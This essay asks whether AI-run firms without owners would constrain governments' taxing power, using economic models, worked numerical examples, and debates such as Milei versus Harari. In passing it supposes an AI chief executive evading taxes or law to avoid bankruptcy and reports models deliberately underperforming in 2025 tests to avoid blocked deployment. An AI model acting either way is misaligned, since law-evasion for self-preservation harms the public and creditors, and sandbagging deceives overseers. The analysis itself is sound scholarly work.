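So the model supports Block's story about the months after an election but contradicts the idea of a permanent ceiling on redistribution. How much this should reassure a government depends on how long firms go on expecting a tax rise. If parliament passes the tax only once, firms delay some projects and then build them, but if every election brings the prospect of another rise, firms may spend most years delaying projects, as they would in the year before a tax rise. Similarly, in Wallerstein and Przeworski's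 result, capital mobility tightens the limits on taxing capital only when investors expect taxes to rise.

Governments can shorten the wait by introducing the tax immediately. They can also promise to let firms deduct this year's outlays next year, with interest. The project then yields 107.8 and waiting yields 105, as for the new firm. But a firm that suspects the government of planning a surprise tax may doubt this promise too.

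### Three AI-run firms under the same taxes

Przeworski and Wallerstein wrote about human owners, so applying their reasoning to AI-run firms extends it. In the table, three such firms each have the same project, 100 in cash and enough other profits to use the deduction. The first aims for the highest net worth after tax a year from now. The second maximises output, as long as no project makes a loss. The third has to supply a fixed service, such as electricity for a certain number of homes.

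| Decision-maker | 50% tax on the gain | 60% tax on the gain | 60% cash-flow tax in force | 60% cash-flow tax announced for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking owner | Builds, for 6% against 5% | Does not build, for 4.8% against 5% | Builds, for 12% against 5% | Waits, for 105 against 44.8 |
| AI: net worth | Builds | Does not build | Builds | Waits |
| AI: output without a loss | Builds | Builds | Builds | Waits, because building would lose 55.2 |
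| AI: fixed service | Builds if the service needs it | Builds if the service needs it | Builds if the service needs it | Builds if the service needs it and reserves can cover the loss |

The net-worth firm matches the owner in every column. If most AI-run firms had net worth as their objective, a government would face much the same reactions to an ordinary profits tax whether or not anyone owned them.

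The output firm doesn't compare the project with a deposit, since a deposit produces nothing. It builds even under a 99 per cent tax on the gain, because the remaining 0.12 is not a loss. Under an announced cash-flow tax, it builds at rates up to 10.7 per cent, compared with the owner's limit of 6.25 per cent, and waits at higher rates. The weak version of structural dependence applies to such a firm, but most of the strong version does not, because its profits can come very close to zero as long as they don't fall below it.

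The output firm would behave differently if it had to borrow the 100. At 5 per cent interest that it cannot deduct, it would need a gain of at least 5 after tax to avoid a loss. Its limit would then be 58 per cent, the same as the owner's. What the lender could earn elsewhere now affects the firm's decision through its interest costs, even though the firm's objective ignores it.

The service firm responds least to taxes, and that includes tax cuts. If it already supplies all the homes on its list, no concession will persuade it to build more, so a government that wanted growth from it would have to change the firm's target. A higher tax can even make the firm invest more. If it pays for its service out of the gains from commercial projects like this one and needs 6 a year after tax, one project is enough at a 50 per cent tax on gains, but at 60 per cent it needs one and a quarter.

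### What withholding means when nobody can consume

In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, owners can easily withhold investment by consuming the profit. An ownerless firm cannot consume its profit, so if its objective leads it not to invest, the money has to go somewhere else.

The money might go abroad, and then the firm's refusal hurts the country as much as an owner's would. If the firm buys government bonds, the state receives the money and can build something with it. If the firm deposits the money at a domestic bank, the bank may lend it to another company. If it buys land or existing shares, the seller gets the money and decides what to do with it. In each of these domestic cases the project goes unbuilt, but total investment need not fall by 100. It falls if the seller spends the money on consumption, or if the money sits idle because banks find no one who wants to borrow. If the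 money is idle, the government could borrow and spend it, with less risk of inflation than usual because workers and machines would also be idle.

Withholding by an ownerless firm is therefore most serious for a small, open economy, and much less serious for one that can stop money from leaving. Human owners could still spend their money on consumption even if they couldn't move it abroad.

Having no owner who consumes also weakens the anticipation effect. In the table, the net-worth firm waits because it expects to pay 60 per cent of its receipts next year. But a firm pays a tax on uninvested profits only when it stops investing them. Suppose it has good projects for all its money and will have 100 from other business next year. If it builds now, it has 212 next year, reinvests and deducts all of it, and pays no tax. If it waits, it has 205. It can deduct the whole 205 when it invests, but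 has only 100 of receipts to deduct it from. The surplus deduction is worthless as long as the tax office pays no refunds and the firm never expects to owe the tax, so the firm is better off by 7 if it builds now.

A human owner could put off the tax in the same way, but an owner generally wants to spend the money one day, when 112 inside the company will be worth 44.8 after tax. The ownerless firm does not have to plan for that day. A firm that pursues long-run growth will therefore respond to an ordinary profits tax as an owner would, but it may not respond that way to an announced cash-flow tax, the case in which Przeworski and Wallerstein found the dependence.

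A tax that the firm never expects to owe leaves its investment unchanged, but it also raises no money. In Przeworski and Wallerstein's result, a government can move consumption from owners to wage earners without changing investment. An ownerless firm has no owner whose consumption could be moved. Whatever the firm does not reinvest is already available to somebody else. If it reinvests everything, the government can get more for the public only by taking money that would have gone into machines and computing power, which would reduce growth even if the firm never reacted to the tax.

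### Objectives that change or reverse the response

Economists studied firms with unusual objectives long before AI systems could run one. In 1959 the American economist William Baumol proposed that managers of large companies often try to maximize sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders and let the company raise money.

A firm that maximises revenue but must earn a minimum profit can react to a profit tax that a profit-maximiser would ignore. Suppose each unit costs 8 to make, and the firm can sell *Q* units at a price of 20 − *Q*. Profit is highest at 6 units, where it is 36, and 6 units also give the highest profit after tax. Revenue is highest at 10 units, where profit is 20. If shareholders insist on 16 after tax, the revenue-maximiser can make 10 units when the tax is 20 per cent. At 50 per cent it needs a profit of 32 before tax, so it cuts output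 to 8 units and raises its price from 10 to 12.

Baumol's managers still produce more than a profit-maximiser would. But they respond to the tax, while the profit-maximiser doesn't, at least until it decides whether to build another factory. They respond because shareholders demand a minimum profit. With no shareholders, that minimum could be zero, and the firm would make 10 units at any tax on profit below 100 per cent. An AI-run firm might need some surplus to replace worn-out equipment, in which case it would still respond to the tax to some extent.

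In 1958 Benjamin Ward, another American economist, went further with a model of a worker-managed firm, inspired by Yugoslavia. The workers share what is left after costs, and they want the highest income per person. Adding a member raises total income but also splits it among one more person.

In a simple version, *L* workers produce 10√*L* units, each unit sells for 2, and the firm pays a fixed charge of 40 a year. Income per worker is then highest with 16 members, who produce 40 units and take home 2.5 each. If the government raises the fixed charge to 50, the best size grows to 25 members, because spreading the charge over more people reduces each member's share. Output rises to 50 units, and each member takes home 2. If the price instead doubles to 4 while the charge stays at 40, the firm shrinks to 4 members and output falls to 20 units. A tax of a fixed percentage on the members' income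 doesn't change the firm's size or output, because the size that gives the highest income before tax also gives the highest income after it.

Ward assumed that the firm can shed members freely, which real cooperatives may be unwilling to do. That objection does not apply to computers. Someone might well tell an AI system to maximise surplus per unit of computing power, because this sounds like efficiency. Ward's arithmetic would then apply, with servers in place of workers. The system would rent more servers when a licence fee went up and return some when business improved. If a government lowered the fee to encourage production, the system would produce less.

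### Survival as an objective

The Argentine debate about automated companies has produced a different claim about an AI-run firm's objective. Milei set out his plan for them in the Financial Times and called limited liability "a precondition for their existence". The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June 2026, and La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) reproduced much of his column.

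Harari argues that human chief executives want their firms to succeed and fear bankruptcy, but as biological beings they care even more about their own freedom and happiness, and fear ten years in prison. An AI chief executive would care only about the firm. The threat of prison would not deter it, and its analytical skill would make it an expert in legal loopholes. Harari treats bankruptcy as the equivalent of death for such a system and concludes, in words that The Irish Times quotes, that "it would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate".

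Milei accepted the comparison with death but drew the opposite conclusion. In his reply of 18 June, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), he points to a tension between Harari's claim that nobody can punish an AI system and his claim that it would do everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy. If bankruptcy is death, Milei reasons, an AI system has more at stake than an executive who risks prison, so it should keep strictly within the law and take few risks. He thinks it "likely that AI firms will be more risk averse than humans".

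Milei and Harari both assume that the firm's objective is to survive, so which of them is right depends on how close the firm is to failing. Suppose that evading a tax brings a 20 per cent risk that a court dissolves the firm. A healthy firm has a 98 per cent chance of getting through the year if it pays. Evasion would raise its chance of staying solvent to 99 per cent, but the risk of dissolution would cut its overall chance of survival to about 79 per cent, so it obeys the law, as Milei expects. A failing firm has only a 10 per cent chance if it pays. Evasion would raise its chance of staying solvent to 60 per cent and its overall chance of survival to 48 per cent, so it evades the tax, as Harari fears.

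Harari described the second case in a later interview with The Economist. According to Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei*, he said that many human executives would rather risk bankruptcy than twenty years in prison, and that an AI chief executive would lack this restraint. As a sanction for AI systems, he suggested switching them off. That threat adds little for a system that already treats bankruptcy as death and expects it within months, so Milei's argument holds only if the firm still has something to lose.

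The argument also assumes that the firm's objective is survival, and neither man explains why it would be. Bankruptcy ends a company, but the AI model that ran it can go on to run another. A system set to maximise net worth could be much more reckless than Milei expects, because of limited liability. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 95 due in a year. A safe investment turns the assets into 105, which leaves 10 after the debts. A gamble turns them into 150 or 40 with equal chances, which leaves the firm with 55 or nothing after the debts, an average of 27.5. A net-worth maximiser therefore gambles, even though the gamble shrinks the assets to 95 on average, and the creditors bear the loss. A firm that put survival first would take the safe investment.

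The survival objective has mixed effects on a government's dependence on investment. A firm that fears for its solvency may hoard cash as soon as it hears of a new tax, so investment could fall in anticipation of the tax even without an owner. Yet some taxes would make the firm more willing to take risks. Suppose that the familiar project returns either 144 or 80, for the same average of 112, and that the firm fails if it ends the year with less than 90. Without a tax, it rejects the project and takes its safe 5 per cent. With a 50 per cent tax on gains that also refunds half of any loss, the project leaves it with 122 or 90. It survives either way, and the average of 106 exceeds the 105 from the outside option, so it builds. The economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave showed in 1944 that a tax which shares losses can encourage risky investment in this way. If the tax refunds nothing,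 the bad outcome is still 80 and the firm still refuses.

Milei and Harari both argue from incentives, and their arguments depend on an objective that someone still has to choose. Neither offered evidence of how AI systems act when a business runs short of money, which experiments with AI agents have begun to study.

### Whether competition would choose the objective

Competition may override the founders' decision on that choice. Milei stresses in his reply that companies have to compete, and that an incorporated company is always "one step away from irrelevance". If firms that ignore returns lose out to firms that pursue them, the economy could end up full of profit-seekers whatever their founders intended. Competition would then do the owner's work across the economy, even if no firm had an owner.

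Growth rates lend this view some support. Two ownerless firms start with 100 each and reinvest everything. One looks for the best returns and earns 12 per cent a year, while the other ignores returns and earns 4 per cent. After twenty years the first has about 965 and the second about 219, so the first firm's share of their combined assets has grown from half to more than four fifths.

Careless firms would fail where differences are as large as this one. The theory of structural dependence, however, is about firms that turn down a project because a tax has made it slightly worse than the alternative. In the first example, the 60 per cent tax on gains left a return of 4.8 per cent at home, against 5 per cent elsewhere. A firm that always took the better option would have 265 after twenty years, and one that stayed at home out of habit would have 255. The second firm might survive competition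 indefinitely with a gap of that size, and its factories would then stay in the country despite the tax.

Price competition may even have the opposite effect. A firm whose owners require 5 per cent cannot sell the project's output for less than 105 before tax. An ownerless firm that only has to cover its costs can sell it for 100 and win the customers. But at that price it would earn no surplus to fund expansion, and buyers it couldn't supply would have to return to the more expensive firm.

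## The view that output can fall without anyone deciding to withhold it

An ownerless firm that sells at cost cannot expand because it has no surplus to invest. A tax can have the same effect by taking a firm's surplus, so policy could lower investment and output even if no owner, manager or AI system ever calculated a project's return.

Economists have long used this kind of reasoning to explain why markets look orderly. Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, contrasts an account in which everybody calculates correctly and nobody goes bust with one in which people choose at random and those who happen to choose badly run out of money.

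### When the money runs out

In *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, a Spanish translation of his 1962 article, the American economist Gary Becker asked what would happen to demand if consumers did not choose sensibly. He imagined impulsive households, which choose purchases at random, and inert ones, which buy what they bought before whenever they can. Both have limited money. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) uses onions to explain the result. When their price rises, a fixed grocery budget buys fewer of them, so even random shopping baskets contain fewer onions on average.

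Becker extended the argument to what firms buy. Suppose a thousand AI-run firms each have 100 a month to spend and divide it at random between computing power and other supplies, each priced at 1 a unit. On average they buy 50 units of computing power. If a levy raises the price of computing power to 1.25, the most a firm can buy falls from 100 units to 80, and the average falls to 40. An inert firm that tried to repeat last month's purchase of 50 units of each would need 112.5. Because it has only 100, it has to buy less of at least one of them, and its habits determine which.

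The prediction is about the group, but any one impulsive firm may buy more computing power after the levy than before. A government can rely on the average if it depends on thousands of such firms, but not if it depends on three.

Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his consumers take prices as given and somebody still has to set those prices. The objection is weaker in the case of a levy, since the government sets the rate and every firm has to pay it.

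On the selling side, Becker argued that a firm cannot make losses indefinitely, because it would eventually use up everything it has. *Of Microfoundations* concludes from this that more ways of producing cover their costs at higher prices, and some producers have to stop at lower prices. According to Dasgupta (2009), in *Supply Theory*, Becker claimed that market supply may therefore rise and fall with price even if individual firms do not maximise profits. A sales tax that lowers the price producers keep would then reduce supply.

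This limit matters most to firms that want something other than profit. Becker exempts only profit-maximisers from budget limits, because they never give up profit for another aim, as foundations, governments and firms with other objectives do. *Of Microfoundations* misreads him as exempting all producers. For example, an AI-run clinic might be able to earn a profit of 20 a year but spend all of it on free treatment. If a levy on computing power cuts the possible profit to 12, the free treatment has to shrink to 12, even though the clinic's objective has nothing to do with profit.

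Writers on AI agents have begun to describe the same limit. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers software that holds its own funds and buys its own computing power, and counts it as self-funding if

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

where E[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and *C* its operating cost, including model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose an agent takes in 10 a day and spends 8. A 30 per cent levy on revenue leaves it 7, so it loses 1 a day, and a reserve of 60 lasts sixty days. A tax on its profit of 2 would never push it into loss.

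Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reports that an agent built on Automaton, an open-source template for agents, is programmed to conserve resources when its balance runs low and to stop when the balance reaches zero. If the agent reacts only to its balance, it will not react to news of a levy, because the news does not change the balance.

Scarcity can also organise production among AI agents that have no profit objective. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources and temporarily supported one another. Unlike Becker's dice-throwers, these agents were trying to keep operating. How a tax would change their output is a separate question.

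### A tax that changes nothing until somebody collects it

Suppose a firm with capital of 100 earns 12 a year, reinvests whatever it keeps and cannot borrow. With no tax it invests 12, and a 60 per cent tax on its earnings cuts that to 4.8. This is a return response, because the tax has lowered the firm's actual returns, but the firm has made no comparison and could not have invested more.

Now suppose the government announces the tax this year but starts collecting it next year. The firm still has its 12 and invests all of it. A firm that compares returns instead invests nothing at home, because it would again keep only 4.8 per cent there, against 5 per cent elsewhere.

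| This year's investment at home | Firm that reinvests what it keeps | Firm that compares returns |
|---|---|---|
| No tax now or expected | 12 | 12 |
| 60% tax announced for next year | 12 | 0 |
| 60% tax already in force | 4.8 | 0 |

The timing of a fall in investment therefore distinguishes the two explanations. If investment falls after the tax is announced but before it is collected, someone or something is forecasting returns and cutting investment in response. If investment holds up until firms pay and then falls by about the amount of the tax, a shortage of money is enough to explain the fall.

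The test works only if the tax rate is high enough. At 30 per cent, new investment at home would still yield 8.4 per cent after tax, so the firm that compares returns would not react to the announcement either. The two firms would differ only once the tax was due, and only if the firm that compares returns could borrow. It would then keep investing 12, while the firm that cannot borrow would invest 8.4. Lenders also complicate the test, because they may forecast the tax and refuse a loan to a firm that does no forecasting itself.

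Every percentage point of tax takes the same share of investment from a firm that depends on its own earnings, with no threshold like the 58 per cent at which the other firm changes its decision. The loss is small at first. After one year of the 60 per cent tax, the firm earns about 12.6, compared with 13.4 without it. But its capital grows by 4.8 per cent a year instead of 12, so after ten years it has 160 instead of 311.

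In this example the firm still grows. Output falls below its present level only if the tax takes money the firm needs to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose the plant brings in 20 a year in cash and needs 8 of that for replacements, which leaves the 12 in earnings. A tax on earnings can never take any of the 8, but a levy on the whole 20 can. At 60 per cent the levy leaves exactly 8, and at 70 per cent it leaves 6, so the plant starts to shrink.

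The cash-flow tax would avoid the effect, but only because it collects nothing from a firm that reinvests everything. Under the ordinary tax, the 7.2 that the firm can no longer invest goes to the treasury, so total investment falls only if the government spends the money on something other than investment. When an owner moves money abroad, the government cannot invest it instead.

### Firms that disappear

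Armen Alchian (1950) had already argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that an economist can predict how an industry will respond to a change even if none of its firms responds, a stronger claim than Becker would later make. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Eventually, only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will appear to move too, although no traveller has changed course.

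Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and those that make losses disappear. Alchian applied this to a rise in wages. Every businessman might truthfully say that he had not adjusted his workforce, yet firms that used less labour relative to their capital would have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the average firm would end up using less labour.

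A levy on computing power could work in the same way. Suppose three AI-run translation firms each have sales of 100. They spend 30, 45 and 55 on computing power and 40 each on everything else, so their profits are 30, 15 and 5. A levy of 20 per cent on computing power cuts those profits to 24, 6 and −6. The third firm uses up its reserves and closes, which cuts the industry's output by a third. Average spending on computing power, excluding the levy, falls from about 43 to 37.5. This could look like economising, but neither remaining firm has changed how it works.

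A profits tax would not have closed the third firm, because such a tax takes only part of a firm's profit. Selection therefore constrains governments mainly when they raise firms' costs or tax their sales. A profits tax can still contribute to closures by reducing the reserves that firms need in bad years.

The missing output may also come back. Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever visibly succeeds, and software is easy to copy. Anyone with the money and the computing power could set up another translation firm modeled on the cheapest one. The fall in output would then last only until the new firms were running, which may not be long enough to worry a government.

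### Where losses do not close a firm

Selection works only if firms compete and losses have consequences. Alchian stressed that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". If the third translation firm had no rivals, it could raise its prices to cover the levy and lose only the customers who would not pay more. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report that Stephen Enke, another early proponent, limited his version to firms in active competition and excluded isolated monopolies, so it would not apply to a country with one dominant AI-run supplier.

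Someone else may also cover a producer's losses. *Of Microfoundations* argues that producers cannot run at a loss forever because of the institutions they operate under, and that other institutions would give other results. Becker wrote in a footnote that a firm fails only when its profits and its income from other sources together fall below zero. Milton Friedman, who made the boldest claims for selection, conceded in a passage quoted by *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) that outside resources can keep an unprofitable business going. If the state is expected to supply those resources, the firm has a soft budget constraint, and a levy adds to the cost borne by the public budget instead of reducing the firm's output.

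Private investors can also keep loss-making firms producing. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that buy inputs only with money they have kept. Under reasonable conditions, profit-maximisers eventually drive the others out. This result could fail when investors were allowed to put money into firms. Investors with mistaken expectations might keep backing firms that did not maximise profit, and their wealth could even grow. AI-run firms with enthusiastic backers might therefore make losses for years without cutting production.

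An ownerless firm is more exposed to selection because it has no shareholders to rescue it, but it also pays no dividends. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey describes work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms whose owners want the highest expected value of future dividends. Such owners take out so much money that a run of losses can always bankrupt the firm, so the most profitable rule does not give the firm its best chance of survival. An ownerless firm that kept all its earnings could survive a much longer run of losses. Whether this would outweigh the lack of shareholders would depend on how much the firm had saved before the levy was imposed.

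Selection may be slow in any case. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* asks whether the process is fast and precise enough to assume that survivors are efficient. Alchian himself warned against reading too much into survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level again with the other player. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm badly suited to a new tax might likewise survive for a long time by luck.

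### When conditions make the work harder

An AI system also needs computing power, data and permission to act, and a policy can reduce any of these while the firm has plenty of money. Suppose a new rule requires a person to approve every order. If a firm receives 1,000 orders a day and its staff can check 600, it delivers 600. A limit on electricity for data centres might force the firm to run a smaller model, and a privacy law might remove the records it uses to predict demand. Each of these policies can reduce output even if the system has no information about the policy.

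Small losses of quality can add up to a large loss of output. Suppose a job has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If the system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes about 61 per cent of its jobs. At 98 per cent, it completes about 36 per cent, so a loss of one percentage point per step cuts finished work by about two-fifths. A system that caught and corrected its own errors would lose less. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any AI-run firm.

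Returns fall in these cases too, but because output has fallen, which reverses the order in Block's argument. Cutting the profits tax would therefore not bring back the missing data or get the other 400 orders approved. Officials who needed the output would have a reason to relax data rules and give data centres priority for electricity, but no reason to keep taxes low.

The two can overlap when money is tight. A firm that pays for computing power out of its after-tax income may have to switch to a cheaper model. The firm then makes more mistakes, loses customers, and can afford even less computing power the next year.

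### Which declines officials would act on

A decline can restrain a government in the way Block described only if officials foresee it and connect it to their policy. Foreseeing it may be easier here than with investors, because a finance ministry can calculate how much a tax will take from firms that reinvest their earnings, whereas business confidence depends on what thousands of people believe. Under Alchian's argument, officials could even be the only ones looking ahead, since an outside observer can predict how a tax will affect a group of firms that do not foresee the effect themselves. He cautioned that such predictions are less certain when firms were far from the best arrangement to begin with. In the translation example, the forecast depends on knowing that the third firm had a profit of 5, because no firm would have closed if that profit had been 15.

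The restraint is weaker because the damage builds slowly. If a government taxes the firm in the reinvestment example, it sees no effect when it announces the tax and little in the first year. The large gap in capital opens up over a decade, and ministers who expect an election in two years could well accept that.

The decline is harder to connect to the policy, because AI systems also fail for reasons unrelated to it. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies of AI agents, each meant to run for 15 days. The one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini recorded only two crimes but ended after seven days because its agents failed to prioritise their own survival, which a tax cut would not have changed.

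If failures of this kind are common, they can hide the effect of a tax. Suppose 10 per cent of AI-run firms fail each year without a tax, and 12 per cent fail with one. Among 200 firms, the expected number of failures rises from 20 to 24, and chance alone often moves the count by that much. Among 20,000 firms, it rises from 2,000 to 2,400, while chance would rarely move the count by more than 100. But having more firms makes the effect easier to detect only if they fail independently. If most of them run on the same model, one faulty update could close thousands in the same month that a new tax begins, and officials might blame the tax.

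Prices can mislead officials as well. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, prices shift as firms change their output, and those shifts affect which firms are profitable. If prices are sensitive enough, output can keep rising and falling indefinitely with no change in policy.

A model may also underperform on purpose, but output would then fall because of a choice. Some models did this in 2025 tests by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, after reading that high scores could prevent their deployment.

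Officials could separate some of these causes by introducing a rule in one region before another. If output fell only where the rule applied, they would have grounds to soften the rule, whoever owned the firms. If output fell equally in both regions, they would do better to look for a fault in the model.

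## The view that dependence on AI is a different kind of constraint

If officials tried a higher tax in one region and output held up, they would know that they could raise the tax, but not whether they could do without the AI systems they were taxing.

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, nearly all of it from AI-run firms. A tax rise cuts output to 70 if the firms respond to returns, and leaves it at 100 if they don't. Switching the systems off cuts output to 10 in either case.

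Block's investors constrain a government through the 30. The 90 measures how indispensable the systems are, and that dependence constrains a government even when the tax rise costs nothing. Officials would then want to keep the systems running rather than protect the firms' profits, and they would think hard before banning the model that the firms run on.

Officials need to be more careful with policies that are more likely to stop the AI systems. If a year-long halt would cost 90, a safety rule with a 10 per cent chance of causing one has an expected cost of 9. An order to stop for a month-long inspection costs 7.5. A profits tax that has no chance of halting the systems has an expected cost of zero. A government in this position might therefore tax AI-run firms heavily and still be reluctant to inspect them.

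### Power without demands

The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a feature of a relation between two parties and defined it through dependence. Applied to a government and a producer, his definition has two parts. The government depends more on the producer the more it wants what the producer supplies. It depends less the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of the alternative. The producer's power over the government is equal to this dependence:

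power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome if it tried. Others can observe that power only when A demands something B would rather refuse. AI systems that supplied 90 of a country's 100 units and never demanded anything would have great potential power over its government, but nobody would observe it.

A software company that can revoke a licence, a foreign state that controls the supply of chips, or a few engineers with the right passwords could each stop AI-run production, or demand something in return for keeping it running. None of them would need a claim to the profits to do this. Removing a firm's investing owner removes the party most likely to react to a tax, but it leaves others able to halt production.

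In Emerson's account, dependence runs both ways, so a government also has power over a producer that needs something from it. A profit-seeking firm wants lower taxes, and officials can offer them in return for a new plant. They can't influence a firm that ignores profit this way. Such a firm still needs electricity and legal permission, but officials who badly need its output can hardly threaten to withhold either.

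Emerson also asked whether groups value a role because it matters or because few people can fill it. A baseball team might value its pitcher more than its centre fielder because he contributes more, or because good pitchers are harder to find. Emerson thought scarcity was decisive. The same distinction applies to AI-run firms. If ten of them share the 90 equally, and the others can take over a failed firm's customers within a month, losing one firm removes only 0.75. No single firm is then indispensable, even though AI-run production as a whole is. But if all ten run on the same model, whoever can withdraw it has power over the entire 90.

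Emerson described four ways a dependent party can restore the balance. It can want the thing less, find other sources, give the stronger party something new to value, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them. A government could accept lower output, keep a second supplier, or agree on a common policy with its neighbours. Emerson's main example of something new to value was status, which might win over the head of a computing company but would have no effect on a system set to supply electricity.

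### What makes the systems hard to replace

The output lost in a shutdown also depends on how long recovery takes. If a second supplier can restore full output within a month, the country loses 7.5. If people have to relearn the work, and output starts at 10 and rises by 15 a year, the country loses 90 in the first year, 75 in the second and 315 in total before output returns to 100.

People may have to relearn the work because they stopped training for it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as a task looks likely to be automated, even before AI systems can do it. If a government announces that it will allow AI systems to audit company accounts from next year, fewer students may enrol in accountancy this year. That would be an anticipation effect, because the policy lowers the expected return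 on training. Students could therefore respond strongly to a policy's effect on expected returns even if AI-run firms do not respond to returns at all.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho adds in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that learners would have fewer successful people to imitate. He thinks skills could then decline even in work where people would otherwise have kept an advantage over AI. He explores a general collapse of human productivity as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome.

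Replacing AI systems takes even longer when they depend on one another. The political theorist Langdon Winner observed in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that advanced technologies generally need other technologies to work, and form "a chain of reciprocal dependency". A wholesaler might use AI systems for ordering, payments and deliveries. If its staff need a month to take over ordering, three months for payments and a year for deliveries, customers get nothing for a year, because goods reach them only when all three work.

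Substitutes may also be scarce. Carvalho points out that AI systems can do many kinds of mental work and that their makers can sell them worldwide. A few companies could therefore control what he calls "a large part of the world's cognitive labor force". Whether they do depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up with the leading models. A country with its own copy of a usable model and the computers to run it would have a substitute even if the leading company had no serious competitor.

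Officials may not know how much they would lose until the AI systems stop. Winner suggested a way to find out, which he called "epistemological Luddism". People would agree in advance to disconnect from a chosen technology for a time and study the needs, habits and discomforts that emerged. He was not proposing to smash machines, and he ruled out anything that would endanger life.

A government could measure its dependence on AI systems by running selected offices without them for a week each year. The drill would reduce that dependence somewhat by preserving some skills. It could also lead the government to underestimate its dependence, because offices can get through a week on existing stocks, and staff who remember the old procedures will cope better than their successors would.

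### Adapting to what the systems need

Winner argues more broadly that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Cars needed factories, repair shops, fuel supplies and highways before they could become an ordinary part of life. A society that has chosen a means must also supply what Winner calls the "means to the means". A society that runs on electricity has to build enough power stations, and anyone who objects looks foolish or malicious. Winner thinks it matters little who is in office, because any intelligent person with accurate information would have to make much the same decision.

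Like Block, Winner explains why officials of different parties end up doing similar things without conspiring. Block's officials are trying to keep investment profitable, while Winner's are trying to keep a system running. The two aims sometimes lead to the same policy, so the policy alone does not show which aim is behind it. Winner notes that governments often make changes to attract a technology before it arrives, and a state might relax its planning laws for data centres that nobody has yet proposed. But Brandenburg made similar efforts to attract Tesla, which has shareholders and could have built elsewhere.

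Winner also describes "reverse adaptation", in which large technical organisations change society's goals to match what they can do. One of his examples is NASA, which, after the moon landings, proposed a space shuttle, missions to other planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the basic argument was always that the country should not let such a capable organisation fall apart.

NASA is a useful case because it had no shareholders, although its contractors did. Winner also cites railways and oil companies, but they had owners, so it is hard to tell how much they won favours because the technology required them and how much because the owners wanted profits. NASA's staff, however, had careers to protect. An AI system would look for new missions, as NASA did, only if its objective rewarded survival or growth. Winner presented his theory as a hypothesis and did not test it.

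Adaptation can also hide the constraint. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a change of values that makes it less painful to give in to a stronger party without reducing the dependence. Officials who have spent ten years relaxing rules for AI systems may come to believe that the rules were bad anyway. An outside observer would find no disagreement and might conclude that officials were acting freely. Studies of business power face the same difficulty when a minister drops the idea of a tax before anyone has proposed it.

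### States that no longer need their citizens

A government that relies more on AI systems may need people less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens' interests partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the police, and they can refuse an order. If AI systems did most of this work, elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters.

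Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little from their citizens. On this account, people who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its revenue to keep the army and the social elite loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effects.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison. They also cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

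(1 − *α*) ÷ [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)]

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* reflects how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American income at around 60 per cent, so *α* is about 0.4. With *ε* set at 1 for illustration, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5 per cent of national income. If automation pushes *α* up to 0.9, the maximum falls to about 9 per cent, and the state has to raise most of its revenue from other sources.

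The comparison with oil may understate the effect of AI, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. It may also overstate the effect, since Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has when the revenue starts. Irwin and colleagues draw a similar lesson and want governments to tax AI before those governments lose their reason to look after citizens. But a successful tax would also make the state more reliant on AI revenue, which is what Irwin and colleagues worry about.

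The AI researcher Tom Davidson answered Kulveit and colleagues in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that states may care less about citizens whose labour has lost its value. But he doubts that everyone would lose power, because some people would still own AI companies or run governments. If AI systems did what these people wanted and told them the truth, he sees little reason for the owners and leaders to compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. He expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials.

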